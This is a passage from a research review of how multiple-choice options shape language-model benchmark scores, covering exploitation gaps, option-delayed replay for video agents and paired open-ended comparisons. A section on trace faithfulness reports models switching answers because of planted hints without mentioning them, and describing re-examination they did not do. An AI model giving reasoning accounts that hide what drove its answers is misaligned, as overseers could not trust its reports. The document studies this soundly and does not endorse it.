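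Finally, Claude may fall back on the options when it is stuck, as people seem to. Its accuracy was lowest on inductive, spatial and analogical puzzles, the three types with mostly image options. Difficulty did not explain the gap between benchmarks, but it could still have an effect within a single benchmark. It could also combine with the other explanations, since a figure that is hard to describe is probably also hard to reason about in text.

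### Drawing and describing the same options

To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change only the form of each puzzle's options. One version would show four drawings, and another would describe the same drawings in text. The experiment should also vary how easy the answer is to name. The same rule could govern a grid of red squares and blue circles or a grid of irregular shapes. With two forms of options for each grid, every puzzle would have four versions.

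| Main cause of option-first traces | Where they should be common |
|---|---|
| Comparing pictures is difficult | With drawn options, even if the answer is easy to name |
| The answer is hard to put into words | With irregular shapes, both drawn and described |
| The rule is hard to find, or allows many answers | On the same puzzles in all four versions |

The experiment needs another control, since models can do worse on a question simply because it is shown as an image. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA-Bench*, gave more than 30 models 1,500 questions both as text and as pictures of that text. GPT-5.2 fell from 69.5% to 57.8%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81.9% to 80.3%. Such losses can occur even when models read the text correctly. In *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026), models also did worse on mathematics problems shown as images, and they had extracted the text correctly in 92%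 of the cases they got wrong. Presumably they would have got some of these wrong as text too. A fifth version of each puzzle should therefore show the written descriptions as an image. If option-first traces increase there as well, the cause is the image format and not the difficulty of comparing drawings.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) separated reading errors from reasoning errors by having models extract the text from an image and then solve the problem from that text in a separate query. A similar check for drawn options could have a model describe each option in one session and choose among its own descriptions in another. If the model does badly with its own descriptions but well with accurate ones, it is misreading the drawings.

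Writing fair descriptions is probably the hardest part. "An arrow pointing left beside two circles" reveals that direction and number matter, which the model would otherwise have to work out. The writer should not know which option is correct, and should describe the same features of every option in the same order. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) shows how fine the details can get. It uses problems from IsoBench, which presents the same information for each problem in a visual and a textual form. When the study gave models a drawing of a network with the start and end points marked by colour, it added a sentence about the colours. It left that sentence out of the table version.

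Some subjects avoid the problem because they already have two exact notations. A chess position, for example, can be a picture of a board or a short string of letters and numbers. *SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) used four such subjects to compare 21 models on equivalent problems in textual and visual notation. The models often did worse on the visual version, and their answers to the two versions agreed relatively rarely. Researchers could adapt problems like these by keeping the stem the same and changing only the notation of the options.

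No published study appears to have compared the strategies models use when the same options are given as text and as images. *VISTA-Bench* and *SEAM* change the form of the whole problem and measure accuracy, not strategy. Winoground, an older benchmark, comes closer because it keeps the content fixed while the options change from text to images. *BEiTScore* (2026) describes each item as two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order. The model has to pick the caption for an image and the image for a caption. But the stem also changes, from an image to text, and a score for each direction doesn't show how the model chose.

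Even perfect descriptions would change what some puzzles test. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *VisuLogic*, a benchmark of 1,000 visual problems, because they thought existing tests relied too much on text descriptions, which let models reason through language alone. This change would be a defect in a benchmark of visual reasoning, but it is acceptable in a study of strategy, since the aim is to find out what the descriptions change.

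### What a trace can leave out

The options could have influenced Claude's answer without appearing in the trace. Studies of internal states, covered later, look for signs that a model chose its answer before it started writing. A simpler method is to plant a hint in the question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the trace mentions the hint.

In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) added hints to 100 two-option questions about which object in a photograph is closer to the camera. They marked one option with asterisks, swapped the order of the options, or thickened the box around one object. For each question, the hint favoured the right answer in one version and the wrong answer in another. When the model answered the first version correctly and the second incorrectly, GPT-4.1 judged whether the reasoning trace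 gave the hint as a reason.

Models without reinforcement learning for reasoning almost never mentioned the hints. Models with that training mentioned them more often, but mainly when the hints were obvious and in the text. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or whether an object was on the left or right. In a separate test, text-only models saw examples in which the correct answer was always the first option, and they also rarely mentioned this pattern in their traces.

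Recent models do this too, though it varies a lot by model and task. Rahimiakbar and colleagues took questions that each model had answered correctly and added an image mark and a text hint favouring the same wrong option. On questions about art style and visual similarity, GPT-6 Luna switched to the wrong option in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned either hint. Claude Haiku 5.5 switched in 19 of 21 but did not mention the hints in only four. On questions about coloured polygons, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite switched in 20 of 42 cases and mentioned a hint every time. These samples are small, and the hints were deliberately misleading.

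A trace of this kind can look answer-first. In one of the same study's examples, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly reports that an eight-sided polygon is purple. When the image includes a mark that favours the option "red", the model reports that the polygon is red and chooses that option, without mentioning the mark. The trace reads as if the model had identified the polygon's colour first and then matched it to an option.

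Models may also be less likely to mention hints in images than hints in text. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B got both kinds at once and chose the wrong option, it mentioned only the text hint in 35 of 49 traces and only the image mark in three. If options behave like hints, traces would understate the use of image options more than the use of text options, and the true gap in VisualPuzzles would be larger than 26 points. But options may well not behave like hints. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable, and eliminating options is a normal thing to do in a multiple-choice test. Traces may therefore be a better guide to elimination than to, say, a preference for the first option, though nobody seems to have checked.

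Traces can also describe work that made no difference. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying* (2026) tested whether models that claim to re-examine an image notice when researchers have swapped it. Across 800 pairs of images, they mostly didn't, and thinking models were nearly three times as vulnerable as their ordinary counterparts. Models paid more attention to the image when the user told them to look again, but not when they merely said they were looking again. So when Claude writes that option A has the cleanest profile view, it may or may not have gone back to the picture. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, likewise found that corrupting the visual information in models' reasoning barely changed their accuracy.

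The text of a trace can affect the model's answer. *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) examined traces that contained conflicting descriptions of the same image. The researchers added two of these descriptions to the end of a trace and let the model continue. In one experiment, the answer followed whichever description came first, and accuracy was 89.4% or 13.9% depending on the order. An early written judgement about an option might sway the final choice in the same way, even if it began as a guess. But Balasubramanian and colleagues found traces in which the model argued correctly for one option and then abruptly chose the other, sometimes without any explanation. Such a trace is answer-first by the usual definition, even though the scored answer didn't come from the written solution.

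## Experiments that change when the options appear

A reasoning trace doesn't reliably show how much the written reasoning contributed to the answer, so some experiments withhold the options until the model has finished reasoning. If a model concludes that a taxi went 14 miles before it sees the options 12, 15, 17 and 20, those options didn't shape its reasoning. The question and options stay the same, so researchers can compare accuracy with early and late options without classifying traces. However, a model that memorised a public benchmark in training may remember the options before seeing them.

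### Options before reasoning, after it or never

Raman and colleagues ran 27 models, most of them open-weight, on 15 benchmarks under these conditions:

| Condition | What the model does | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Options first | Sees the stem and options, reasons, then picks | All |
| No options | Sees the stem, reasons, then writes its own answer | All |
| Options last, immediate choice | Reasons from the stem alone, then sees the options and picks a letter at once | Non-reasoning models |
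| Options last, more reasoning | Reasons from the stem alone, then sees the options and may reason again before picking | Reasoning models |

In both conditions where the options appear late, the model also sees its earlier working and has to pick the option that best matches its answer. Raman and colleagues preferred this to using a second model as a judge because the judge might add its own biases. They also ran versions that included "none of the above" as an option, a fix discussed later.

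The questions had to make sense without options, so the team dropped those whose stems contained phrases such as "which of the following" or broke off mid-sentence. This cut MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 12,032 questions to 7,130. Benchmarks that were originally open-ended needed options, and for most of these the team used existing multiple-choice versions whose distractors came from wrong answers by 60 open models.

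### The exploitation gap

The exploitation gap has a simple formula. Let *A*_FT be accuracy in the open-ended format ("free text") and *A*_MC accuracy with *k* options shown first. With *A*_FT as the share solved and no distractors eliminated, the simple model of the score predicts an accuracy of

*A*_FT + (1 − *A*_FT)/*k* = 1/*k* + *A*_FT(*k* − 1)/*k*.

Subtracting this from *A*_MC gives the exploitation gap *E*:

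*E* = (*A*_MC − 1/*k*) − *A*_FT(*k* − 1)/*k*.

A model might score 0.90 with four options and 0.60 without them. The first part is then 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65 and the second is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45, so *E* = 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20. Lucky guesses account for 10 points of the 30-point difference, and the other 20 need another explanation.

For a twenty-point gap, a model that still solves its original 60% must get three quarters of the remaining questions right, when blind guessing would give it one quarter. To do that by elimination alone, it would have to rule out about 2.7 of the three distractors on each of those questions and never rule out the correct answer. That seems too good for elimination, so a gap this large is reason to suspect that the options also helped the model solve some questions.

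### Which models gained

Before correction for lucky guesses, every model above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 points higher with the options first than with no options, and the differences were even larger for reasoning models. After the correction, the gap tended to grow with model size. Most of the leading open reasoning models had a larger gap than any non-reasoning model.

Small models tended to do worse with options than without. Raman and colleagues attribute this to difficult distractors, which can draw a weak model away from an answer it would otherwise have reached. Options can also lower the scores of reasoning models. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed the options from HiToM, a benchmark about what story characters believe, and reasoning models improved substantially. With the options shown, these models had often abandoned step-by-step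 deduction and looked for superficial reasons to pick one. Without the options, the score of the non-reasoning Qwen3-8B fell from 0.557 to 0.510. Strong models commonly score higher with options, but showing the options does not always raise scores.

Nearest-match selection accounted for only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models answered correctly with options but not without them, with individual models between 21% and 31%. The share was much higher for some small non-reasoning models, reaching 86% for Gemma-3-12B. Even the 23% may be an overestimate, because the analysis compares the option picked in one run with the wrong answer from a separate open-ended run, and a wrong answer that fell at random among four options would be closest to the correct one about a quarter of the time. Reasoning models also ran with some randomness in their output, so they could probably solve some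 of these questions on one attempt and not on another.

According to Raman and colleagues, the wrong option a model picks is often misleading about the mistake it made. This weakens the case for using distractors to diagnose misunderstandings, at least in models.

The conditions with late options give more direct evidence about timing. However, models sometimes reached the right answer and then failed to pick it from the list. The failure rate was 0.8% for Llama-3-8B and 67.5% for Qwen2.5-32B, which suggests that the difficulty lay more in matching answers to options than in the questions. Raman and colleagues therefore counted a question as correct if the model got it right either in the open-ended format or with late options. The three largest non-reasoning models still scored higher with options first. Because the scoring favoured the late condition, this is fairly strong evidence that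 these models used the options while reasoning.

Reasoning models did better under this generous scoring than with options first, but they could reason a second time after seeing the options. Qwen3 models allow users to switch reasoning off, so the team could let them reason from the stem and then force an immediate choice. With this restriction, they did better when the options came first, and their advantage was larger than that of the non-reasoning models.

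### Errors in the measured gap

The gap depends on how free-text answers are graded, and the grading here was strict. A program checked whether the model's final answer equalled the key as a number or a formula. Suppose the taxi fare is $53 and the key is 15.33 miles. Raman and colleagues write that the program rounds the key to the precision of the model's answer, so "15" should pass. But the code in their appendix converts "15" to 15.0, rounds the key to 15.3 and marks the answer wrong. It would also reject the exact fraction 46/3. A model that reached either answer could easily pick 15.33 from a list.

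Each correct answer that the grader rejects adds to *E*. If the grader wrongly rejects answers to 10% of all questions, the measured gap rises by 10 × (*k* − 1)/*k* points, or 7.5 points with four options. The true gap in the example above would then be 12.5 points, not 20. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happened, but it probably doesn't explain the contrast between reasoning and non-reasoning models, because the same grader checked both.

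When a model's open-ended score is high, the gap can only be small. A model cannot score above 1 with options, so *E* cannot exceed (1 − *A*_FT)(*k* − 1)/*k*. With four options, that ceiling is 30 points for a model that solves 60% of the questions in the open-ended format, and 3.75 points for one that solves 95%. A strong model can therefore have a small gap on an easy benchmark even if it uses the options on every question it can't otherwise solve. One could adjust for this by dividing *E* by its ceiling, but that would magnify any grading errors when *A*_FT is close to 1.

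The third difficulty has become worse since the experiment. A clean test of late options needs a model that stops reasoning when the options arrive, and many no longer do. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models to show no working, but the models still answered at length a third of the time. For some models, Ariel and colleagues prevented this by starting the answer themselves and cutting the model off after a few words. For one commercial model with reasoning switched off, the measured benefit of written reasoning was 2.7 points compared with the answers it gave when told to show no working, and 16.0 points compared with the forced answers. Telling a model to "just pick the letter" therefore doesn't reliably stop it from reasoning. Flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning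 off at all, a problem that *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal benchmarks, reports with GPT-5.6.

### A smaller test on newer models

Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, ran a similar comparison on four small models, using 1,140 MMLU questions and the 1,172 school science questions of ARC-Challenge. In one condition, the model saw the options before reasoning. In the other, it reasoned with the options hidden and then matched its answer to them.

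| Model | MMLU, options first | MMLU, options last | ARC, options first | ARC, options last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1% | 85.8% | 96.2% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.3% | 70.4% | 91.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.6% | 59.6% | 83.6% | 73.6% |

Showing the options late lowered accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons, and the weaker models lost most. In Raman and colleagues' data, by contrast, the largest models gained most from early options. One likely reason for the difference is that Hanna and Feng used the questions unmodified, including 78 MMLU questions with options such as "all of the above", which no model can solve properly from the stem alone. The two Llama conditions also ran on different hosted versions of the model.

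The matching step probably also contributes to the loss from late options. In a version without instructions to reason, Hanna and Feng kept the model's free answer fixed and changed only the order of the options at the matching step. The matched option changed on 13% of MMLU questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 49% for Llama. A model that simply looked up its own answer in the list would probably not be so sensitive to order. With weaker models, much of the loss may therefore come from bad matching rather than from reasoning without the options.

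### Video agents that see the options late

A text question gives the model everything it needs at the outset, but an agent that answers questions about a long video has to look for evidence first. It calls tools one step at a time, perhaps to search for a clip or inspect a frame, and then submits an answer. Seeing the options before the search could influence what the agent looks at as well as what it concludes.

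Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, separated these effects with a method called Option-Delayed Replay. An agent first works through the question in the open-ended format while the software saves its messages and tool results at every step. The researchers can then restore the saved state at any step, add the options, and let the agent continue. If the agent took 12 steps, halfway replay keeps the first six and lets it continue freely, while last-step replay keeps all 12 and makes it choose an option in one final call. They compared both with an ordinary run in which the agent had the options from the start.

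They also had a separate model match the agent's free answer to an option. The matcher received the question, the answer and the options, but not the video or the record of the search. It could return "none", which counted as wrong.

There were three agents and six benchmarks. Deep Video Discovery (DVD) searches captions of the video and runs on OpenAI's o3. Active Video Perception (AVP) works without captions and runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The third, Gaia, is proprietary, and Piercy and colleagues treat it as a black box. These are its scores:

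| Benchmark | Options from start | Options halfway | Options at last step | Free answer matched by separate model | Matcher returned "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 85.5% | 85.1% | 85.5% | 78.4% | 4.4% |
| EgoSchema | 81.0% | 80.2% | 80.8% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| LVBench | 82.3% | 81.1% | 79.2% | 67.8% | 10.0% |
| QBench-Video | 68.3% | 68.1% | 65.6% | 60.8% | 3.2% |
| Perception Test | 80.6% | 81.1% | 78.9% | 73.6% | 8.2% |
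| Video-MME v2 | 67.8% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 8.9% |

Holding the options back until the last step lowered Gaia's score by about 1.5 points on average, while leaving the choice to the matcher lowered it by about 11. The other agents' results were similar. Across all 18 pairings of agent and benchmark, last-step replay scored within 3.4 points of the ordinary score, and it scored higher than the matcher in 17.

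Some of the small losses are real. On LVBench, which has 1,549 four-option questions about 103 long videos, the 95% confidence intervals for the loss at the last step are 1.6 to 4.8 points for Gaia and 1.4 to 5.4 for DVD. But only about four of the 18 intervals clearly exclude zero, before any correction for the number of comparisons. On EgoSchema, which has 500 questions, the intervals for two of the agents include losses of 3 points or more.

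To test whether resuming a saved search changes scores by itself, Piercy and colleagues resumed searches without showing any options and found no systematic shift. They also ran new open-ended searches in which the options appeared only at the final call, and these scored slightly higher than last-step replay.

Seeing the options halfway through changed how the agent searched. Clip searches rose from 4.0% to 10.1% of next actions, and frame inspections fell from 76.2% to 70.2%. The increase in clip searches was about twice as large on questions about the order of events as on questions about text or general meaning. However, the agent did not stop earlier, and the median shift in where it looked in the video was zero seconds.

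These changes did not reliably help. DVD scored higher when it got the options halfway through than when it had them from the start on NExT-QA (82.7% against 81.2%) and Video-MME v2 (47.5% against 45.0%), but lower on QBench-Video (57.9% against 60.9%). AVP's scores mostly stayed within a point. Piercy and colleagues suggest that DVD can use the options at any time because its captions cover the whole video, whereas AVP has already used much of its viewing budget by the halfway point.

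### What the options reveal without the video

Last-step replay keeps the options out of the search, but the agent still sees any clues in them when it chooses an answer. Piercy and colleagues measured these clues by withholding the video. Gaia then scored 38.3% on LVBench, where chance is 25%, and 44.4% on EgoSchema, where chance is 20%. Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answered without an agent, scored 40.4% and 47.6%. Across the six benchmarks, both systems kept about half of their normal accuracy. Counting only accuracy above chance, Gaia kept 26% and Gemini kept 29%.

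One EgoSchema question asks how a person works with clay and a clay mould, and only one option mentions a clay mould. Another asks for two materials, and only one option names two. Simple rules that use no model, such as picking the option that shares the most words with the question, beat chance by 3 to 10 points when the researchers chose the best rule for each benchmark. General knowledge also helps with some questions, such as one about which floor a Tokyo observation deck is on.

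The position of the options doesn't seem to matter much here. Shuffling them changed Gemini's scores by at most 1.3 points. Gemini fell to roughly chance when it had the video without the question or the options.

### During the search or at the final choice

The LVBench scores for Gaia allow a rough division of the advantage:

| Condition | Score | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer, graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% | |
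| Free answer, matched by a separate model | 67.8% | 9.1 |
| Options at last step | 79.2% | 11.4 |
| Options from start | 82.3% | 3.1 |

Only the last 3.1 points depend on having the options during the search. The first 9.1 come from crediting free answers that the grader rejected but that were closest to the key. Some were surely correct answers in different words, and others were near misses, so part of this gain comes from an outside model picking the nearest match.

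The exploitation gap gives a similar division. Random guessing would raise the open-ended accuracy of 58.7% to 69.0%. The gap above that level is 13.3 points when the options are shown from the start and 10.2 points when they appear only at the last step, so by this measure about three quarters of the advantage arises at the final choice. With GPT-5.4 mini, a stricter second grader, open-ended accuracy is 53.3% and the share is about four fifths.

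The clues in the options might account for much of those 10.2 points. If Gaia got 38.3% of its unsolved questions right, as it does on all LVBench questions without the video, it would reach 74.5%, about 5.5 points more than by guessing. This estimate is probably too high, because Gaia is likely to have already solved the questions that are easy to answer without the video.

Piercy and colleagues conclude that most of the multiple-choice advantage arises at answer time, when a video agent has the whole record of its search and can reason about the options before choosing one. Raman and colleagues found that their largest non-reasoning models did worse when the options came late, but those models had to choose a letter immediately. Reasoning models that could think about the options first did not lose accuracy. Both sets of results fit the view that the advantage comes from reasoning with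 the options available. The timing of that reasoning matters much less, provided that the model has the evidence by then.

Last-step replay therefore does not enforce an answer-first strategy. Suppose a question asks how a woman leaves a party, and the agent's free answer is "by taxi". No option mentions a taxi, so the matcher returns "none". The agent still has the notes from its search, which it did without seeing the options, and they mention a bicycle by the door. It compares the options with those notes, picks "by bicycle", and earns the point.

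Abstentions also affect the division in this example. The matcher returned "none" for 10.0% of Gaia's answers on LVBench, whereas an agent in last-step replay always has to choose. If the matcher had guessed at random in those cases, its score would have risen from 67.8% to about 70.3%. If it had been right every time, it would have reached 77.8%, still below Gaia's 79.2% in last-step replay. Abstentions can therefore explain some of the 11.4-point gap but not all of it. For DVD, they could explain the whole gap. Its matcher abstained on 18.8% of LVBench answers, and full credit for those would raise DVD's score from 58.3% to 77.1%, well above the 70.3% it scored in last-step replay.

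A matcher can bias scores even if it never abstains. Hanna and Feng told their matcher to choose the closest option, and it left no more than about 1% of answers unmatched. When they replaced it with a program that compared wording and meaning, GPT-4.1 mini's MMLU score fell from 81.6% to 46.7% on the same free answers. The program left 155 of the 1,140 answers unmatched, which explains at most 14 of the 35 points lost. The rest of the drop must come from answers matched to the wrong option. A low matched score may therefore reflect the matcher as much as the model that wrote the answers.

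The division also depends on the grading threshold and the answer keys. Graders in the video study rated free answers from 0 to 100, and Piercy and colleagues counted 80 or more as correct. At that threshold, last-step replay recovered 79% to 100% of Gaia's advantage over its open-ended score, depending on the benchmark and grader. At a threshold of 50, the range is 33% to 100%. Annotators also rechecked LVBench and changed the correct answer on 313 of the 1,530 questions they judged answerable. With the corrected keys, Gaia scored 86.3% with options from the start and 80.9% with options at the last step, so the part that depends on the search grew from 3.1 points to 5.3. Those 5.3 points are still only a third of the gap between the matched and ordinary scores, but the increase suggests that errors in the keys had hidden some of the benefit of early options.

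To separate the choice from the reasoning at the last step, an experimenter would have to give the agent its full search record and the options, then force an immediate choice. Raman and colleagues could do this with Qwen3 because its reasoning can be turned off.

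## The same questions asked with and without options

The timing experiments mostly kept the options and changed when the model saw them. In a paired comparison, a model answers each question twice, once with the options and once in the open-ended format. Raman and colleagues did this alongside their timing conditions, and several studies from 2026 have done it with newer models on science, news, medicine and long audio recordings. Options raised accuracy in most of these studies, but they lowered it on some questions and lowered models' scores on some safety tests.

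### What else changes when the options go

When questions are asked without options, the results depend partly on how the answers are graded. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 18 models questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, without their options. Five language models judged each answer by majority vote. The judges agreed fairly well with one another, but the voting rule still affected the results. Of the 79 questions with complete results, 10 had no correct answer from any model under the majority rule. That number rose to 19 when all five judges had to approve an answer and fell to 3 when one judge's approval was enough. Trials of grading methods are covered later.

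Some stems also allow more than one good answer. ToMBench tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend. In one question, a girl called Xiao Hong smiles at her friend while they watch other children play, and the model must explain why. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* reports that a model reasoning without the options interpreted the smile as possible agreement to go to the park, which is reasonable but not among the options. The filter that Raman and colleagues used to drop unsuitable stems would not remove this one.

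Even with a perfect grader and a clear stem, producing an answer is a different task from recognising one, as in Frary's spelling test example. A gap in scores between the formats is therefore not by itself a sign that a model is using the options improperly.

The instructions often differ too. In *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) asked models about recordings that last from ten minutes to over two hours. They told models to answer multiple-choice questions with only a letter, but to cite timestamps in their analysis when answering open-ended questions. A model without a separate thinking mode could therefore write out some working on the open-ended questions but not on the multiple-choice ones.

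### Where options raised accuracy

Eleven of Chen's models answered the GPQA questions in both formats. Their average accuracy fell from 66% with options to 51% without, and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. Guessing accounts for much more of the average 15-point drop than of the best model's 14-point drop. A model that solves 51% of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the rest should score about 63%, so the average exploitation gap is about 3 points, compared with about 8 for the best model. The average gap could also come from grading errors, since it would vanish if the judges had rejected correct answers to just under 4% of the questions.

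Chen puts more weight on the questions that every model got wrong. There were 10 in the open-ended format and none with options. But if 18 models guess independently on a four-option question that none of them can solve, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will be right. The multiple-choice result is therefore roughly what guessing would produce.

Gaps were much larger on calculations. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, used 670 problems in atmospheric science. The model chose among four options in one format and wrote a program to compute the answer in the other. Across six models, chance-corrected accuracy was 20 to 39 points higher with options, even when Ran and colleagues accepted any computed result within 20% of the key. This difference is the exploitation gap divided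 by three quarters, so the exploitation gap is about 15 to 29 points.

Some of this gap came from bad answer keys. An audit flagged 19 of the 67 problem templates as defective. Removing their problems raised accuracy without options by 6 to 18 points, but accuracy with options by only 2 to 6. When the key is wrong, a model that computes the right answer is marked wrong, but it may still pick the keyed answer if it sees the options. On the remaining problems, the chance-corrected gap was 12 to 27 points, which corresponds to an exploitation gap of about 9 to 20.

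Having to write a program makes the task harder, but probably not by much for strong models. On a separate set of 436 problems, each model that could code well scored within about 3 points of its prose result when it wrote a program instead. For the weakest models, Ran and colleagues treat the measured gap as an upper bound.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search about same-day BBC reporting in six languages. To test the effect of format, they compared 850 pairs of answers to 150 five-option questions, with one answer in each pair given with the options and one without. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without, depending on which of three language models graded the answers. All three graders agreed on 805 of the 850 answers given without options, so grading noise is unlikely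 to explain much of the gap, though the graders could share a bias.

| Questions | Models | With options | Without options | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Average of 11 | 66% | 51% | 3 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Best in each format | 91% | 77% | 8 points |
| Atmospheric science | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 61.9% | 23 points |
| Atmospheric science | DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 45.8% | 29 points |
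| Atmospheric science | GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 53.0% | 15 points |
| News | Six chatbots | 86.9% | 70.2–71.1% | 10–11 points |

The atmospheric science rows use the full set of problems, including those with defective keys.

In the news study, the uncorrected gap ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini. Much of this difference is probably due to lucky guesses rather than weaker models exploiting options more, because a weaker model has more questions left to guess on. If both models' multiple-choice scores that day matched their main-study averages of 93.7% and 69.0%, their exploitation gaps would be about 7.5 and 11.5 points, a difference of 4 points instead of 11.

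Options may also show which source a news question is based on. English-language reports put Indians at 10–12% of the world's merchant sailors, while the BBC Hindi article behind one question gave 7%. If the options include only one of two conflicting figures, a chatbot that has found both can choose the one listed. Without options, it could give a well-sourced answer and still be marked wrong.

### Nearest-match selection in practice

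Ran and colleagues looked at problems on which a model's program gave an answer far from the correct one. When the same model was given options, it often reached the same wrong value and then picked the closest option. In the clearest cases, the model wrote that its value was not among the options before choosing one. These responses are more direct evidence of nearest-match selection than Raman and colleagues had, since they had to infer it by comparing separate runs. Ran and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

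Models can also choose the correct option without solving the whole problem. Some of the atmospheric problems ask for several quantities, and models earned the point for choosing the right option even when their programs got at least one of them wrong.

Nearest-match selection can't explain every correct answer a model picks but can't produce. One LongAudioSpan question asks when the first customer testimonial begins in a ten-minute recording. The options are 06:42, 08:12, 08:24 and 09:10, and all five commercial models that Huang and colleagues compared chose the correct answer, 08:12. Without the options, they answered 01:14, 04:55, 05:28, 08:31 and 08:44. If each had picked the option closest to its own answer, three would have chosen 06:42 and two 08:24, so none would have been right.

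The options must have helped in some other way. A model could check what happens at each of the four times, which is a form of back-solving, or recognise the right time without being able to recall it. Two of the models quoted the opening words of the testimonial in their free answers, so they had found the right event but did not give the correct time. Across all questions about when something occurs, the models kept 53% of their multiple-choice score in the open-ended format. Scores on counting questions barely changed, perhaps because checking whether there were six knocks or seven still requires counting them.

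### Where options lowered accuracy

The theory-of-mind study found the largest losses when options were included. On the HiToM stories, DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.9% with options and 69.1% without, and Qwen3-8B with reasoning enabled scored 48.1% and 62.9%. The answers appear word for word in the stories, which makes open-ended answers easy to grade. Overly strict grading would have lowered the open-ended scores, so it can't explain why they were higher.

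Options may well distract reasoning models from following the story, as the study argues, but the limit on output length could explain part of the loss. The study capped output at 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) on models that allowed it, and DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly the length of 2,048 tokens of English text. The option lists are long, with 15 places in one example, and a model that works through them all may reach the limit before it answers. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score with options rose to 70.6%, higher than its score without them. Options may still have caused the loss by making the reasoning longer, but in that case a higher limit might remove much of the loss.

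Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems on real patient cases, mostly orthopaedic, chosen for their difficulty. Six cases appeared both with and without options, using the same scans, which gave 42 pairs of verdicts. The systems passed 8 of the 42 with options and 12 without. The difference was small, but the verdict changed in 16 pairs. In 10 of these the system passed only without options, and in 6 it passed only with them.

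One case, about degenerative disease of the neck, accounts for six of those ten. All seven systems passed it without options, but only one passed it with them. In the other five cases, adding options changed six answers from failing to passing and four from passing to failing.

The graders' notes suggest why options can both hurt and help. In free text, a system can pass by mentioning every reasonable treatment, but a forced choice reveals that it hasn't settled on one. On a case with several leg injuries, the options helped systems reach a better diagnosis. Four systems passed with options, but only two passed without them. Most of those that failed without options had missed a second fracture or hadn't diagnosed the injury at all.

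The confidence interval for the share of changed verdicts, 25% to 53%, doesn't show that the effect of format is real, although Sharma and colleagues conclude that it does because it excludes zero. Each system answered each version once, and the same system sometimes gave different answers to the same case on different dates. Some verdicts would therefore have changed if the researchers had asked the same version twice, and nobody measured how many. The neck case is more convincing, since six systems changed in the same direction. The multiple-choice standard was also unusually strict, because a system had to both choose the right option and read the scan correctly to pass.

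LongAudioSpan includes a question that asks for a summary. All five models answered it correctly in their own words, but when given options, four of them chose a distractor that was more dramatic than the right answer.

To see how common such reversals are, Huang and colleagues sorted the pairs of answers by whether the model was right in each format. They set aside the 39% of pairs in which the free answer was only partly right.

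| | Right without options | Wrong without options |
|---|---|---|
| Right with options | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong with options | 6% | 15% |

Adding options changed about three times as many answers from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Still, of the 27 free answers that were clearly right, 6 (22%) had a wrong multiple-choice counterpart. Some of these errors probably come from ordinary variation between runs, and some may come from the instruction to reply with only a letter.

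### Options and unanswerable questions

When a question has no answer, models seem less likely to say so if they are given options. *VisionTrap* (Saadat, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 questions about 300 images of impossible or fictional things. For example, one question about a picture of a mechanical horse asks what the horse consumes to keep its machinery running. Each question had four options, none meant to be plausible, and the model could reply "5" to abstain. The ranges below cover three types of image.

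| Model | Abstained with options | Abstained without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48–74% | 69–93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14–34% | 50–81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15–29% | 47–70% |
| LLaVA 7B | 0–4% | 95–98% |

All four models abstained more often without options on every type of image, but the prompts exaggerate the effect. The prompt without options still included the instruction "just write the option number", and the only number it listed was 5. This may be why LLaVA almost always abstained. It also abstained on 97% of 1,000 ordinary, answerable questions in the same format, so its high abstention rate doesn't show whether it can recognise impossible ones.

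Gemini's result is more informative. Without options, it abstained on about 60% of the unanswerable questions and only 15% of the answerable ones, so it could partly tell them apart. With options, it answered most of the unanswerable questions. Saadat and colleagues did not test the answerable questions with options, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from better judgement and how much from a general tendency to reply "5". These models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

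### Safety benchmarks

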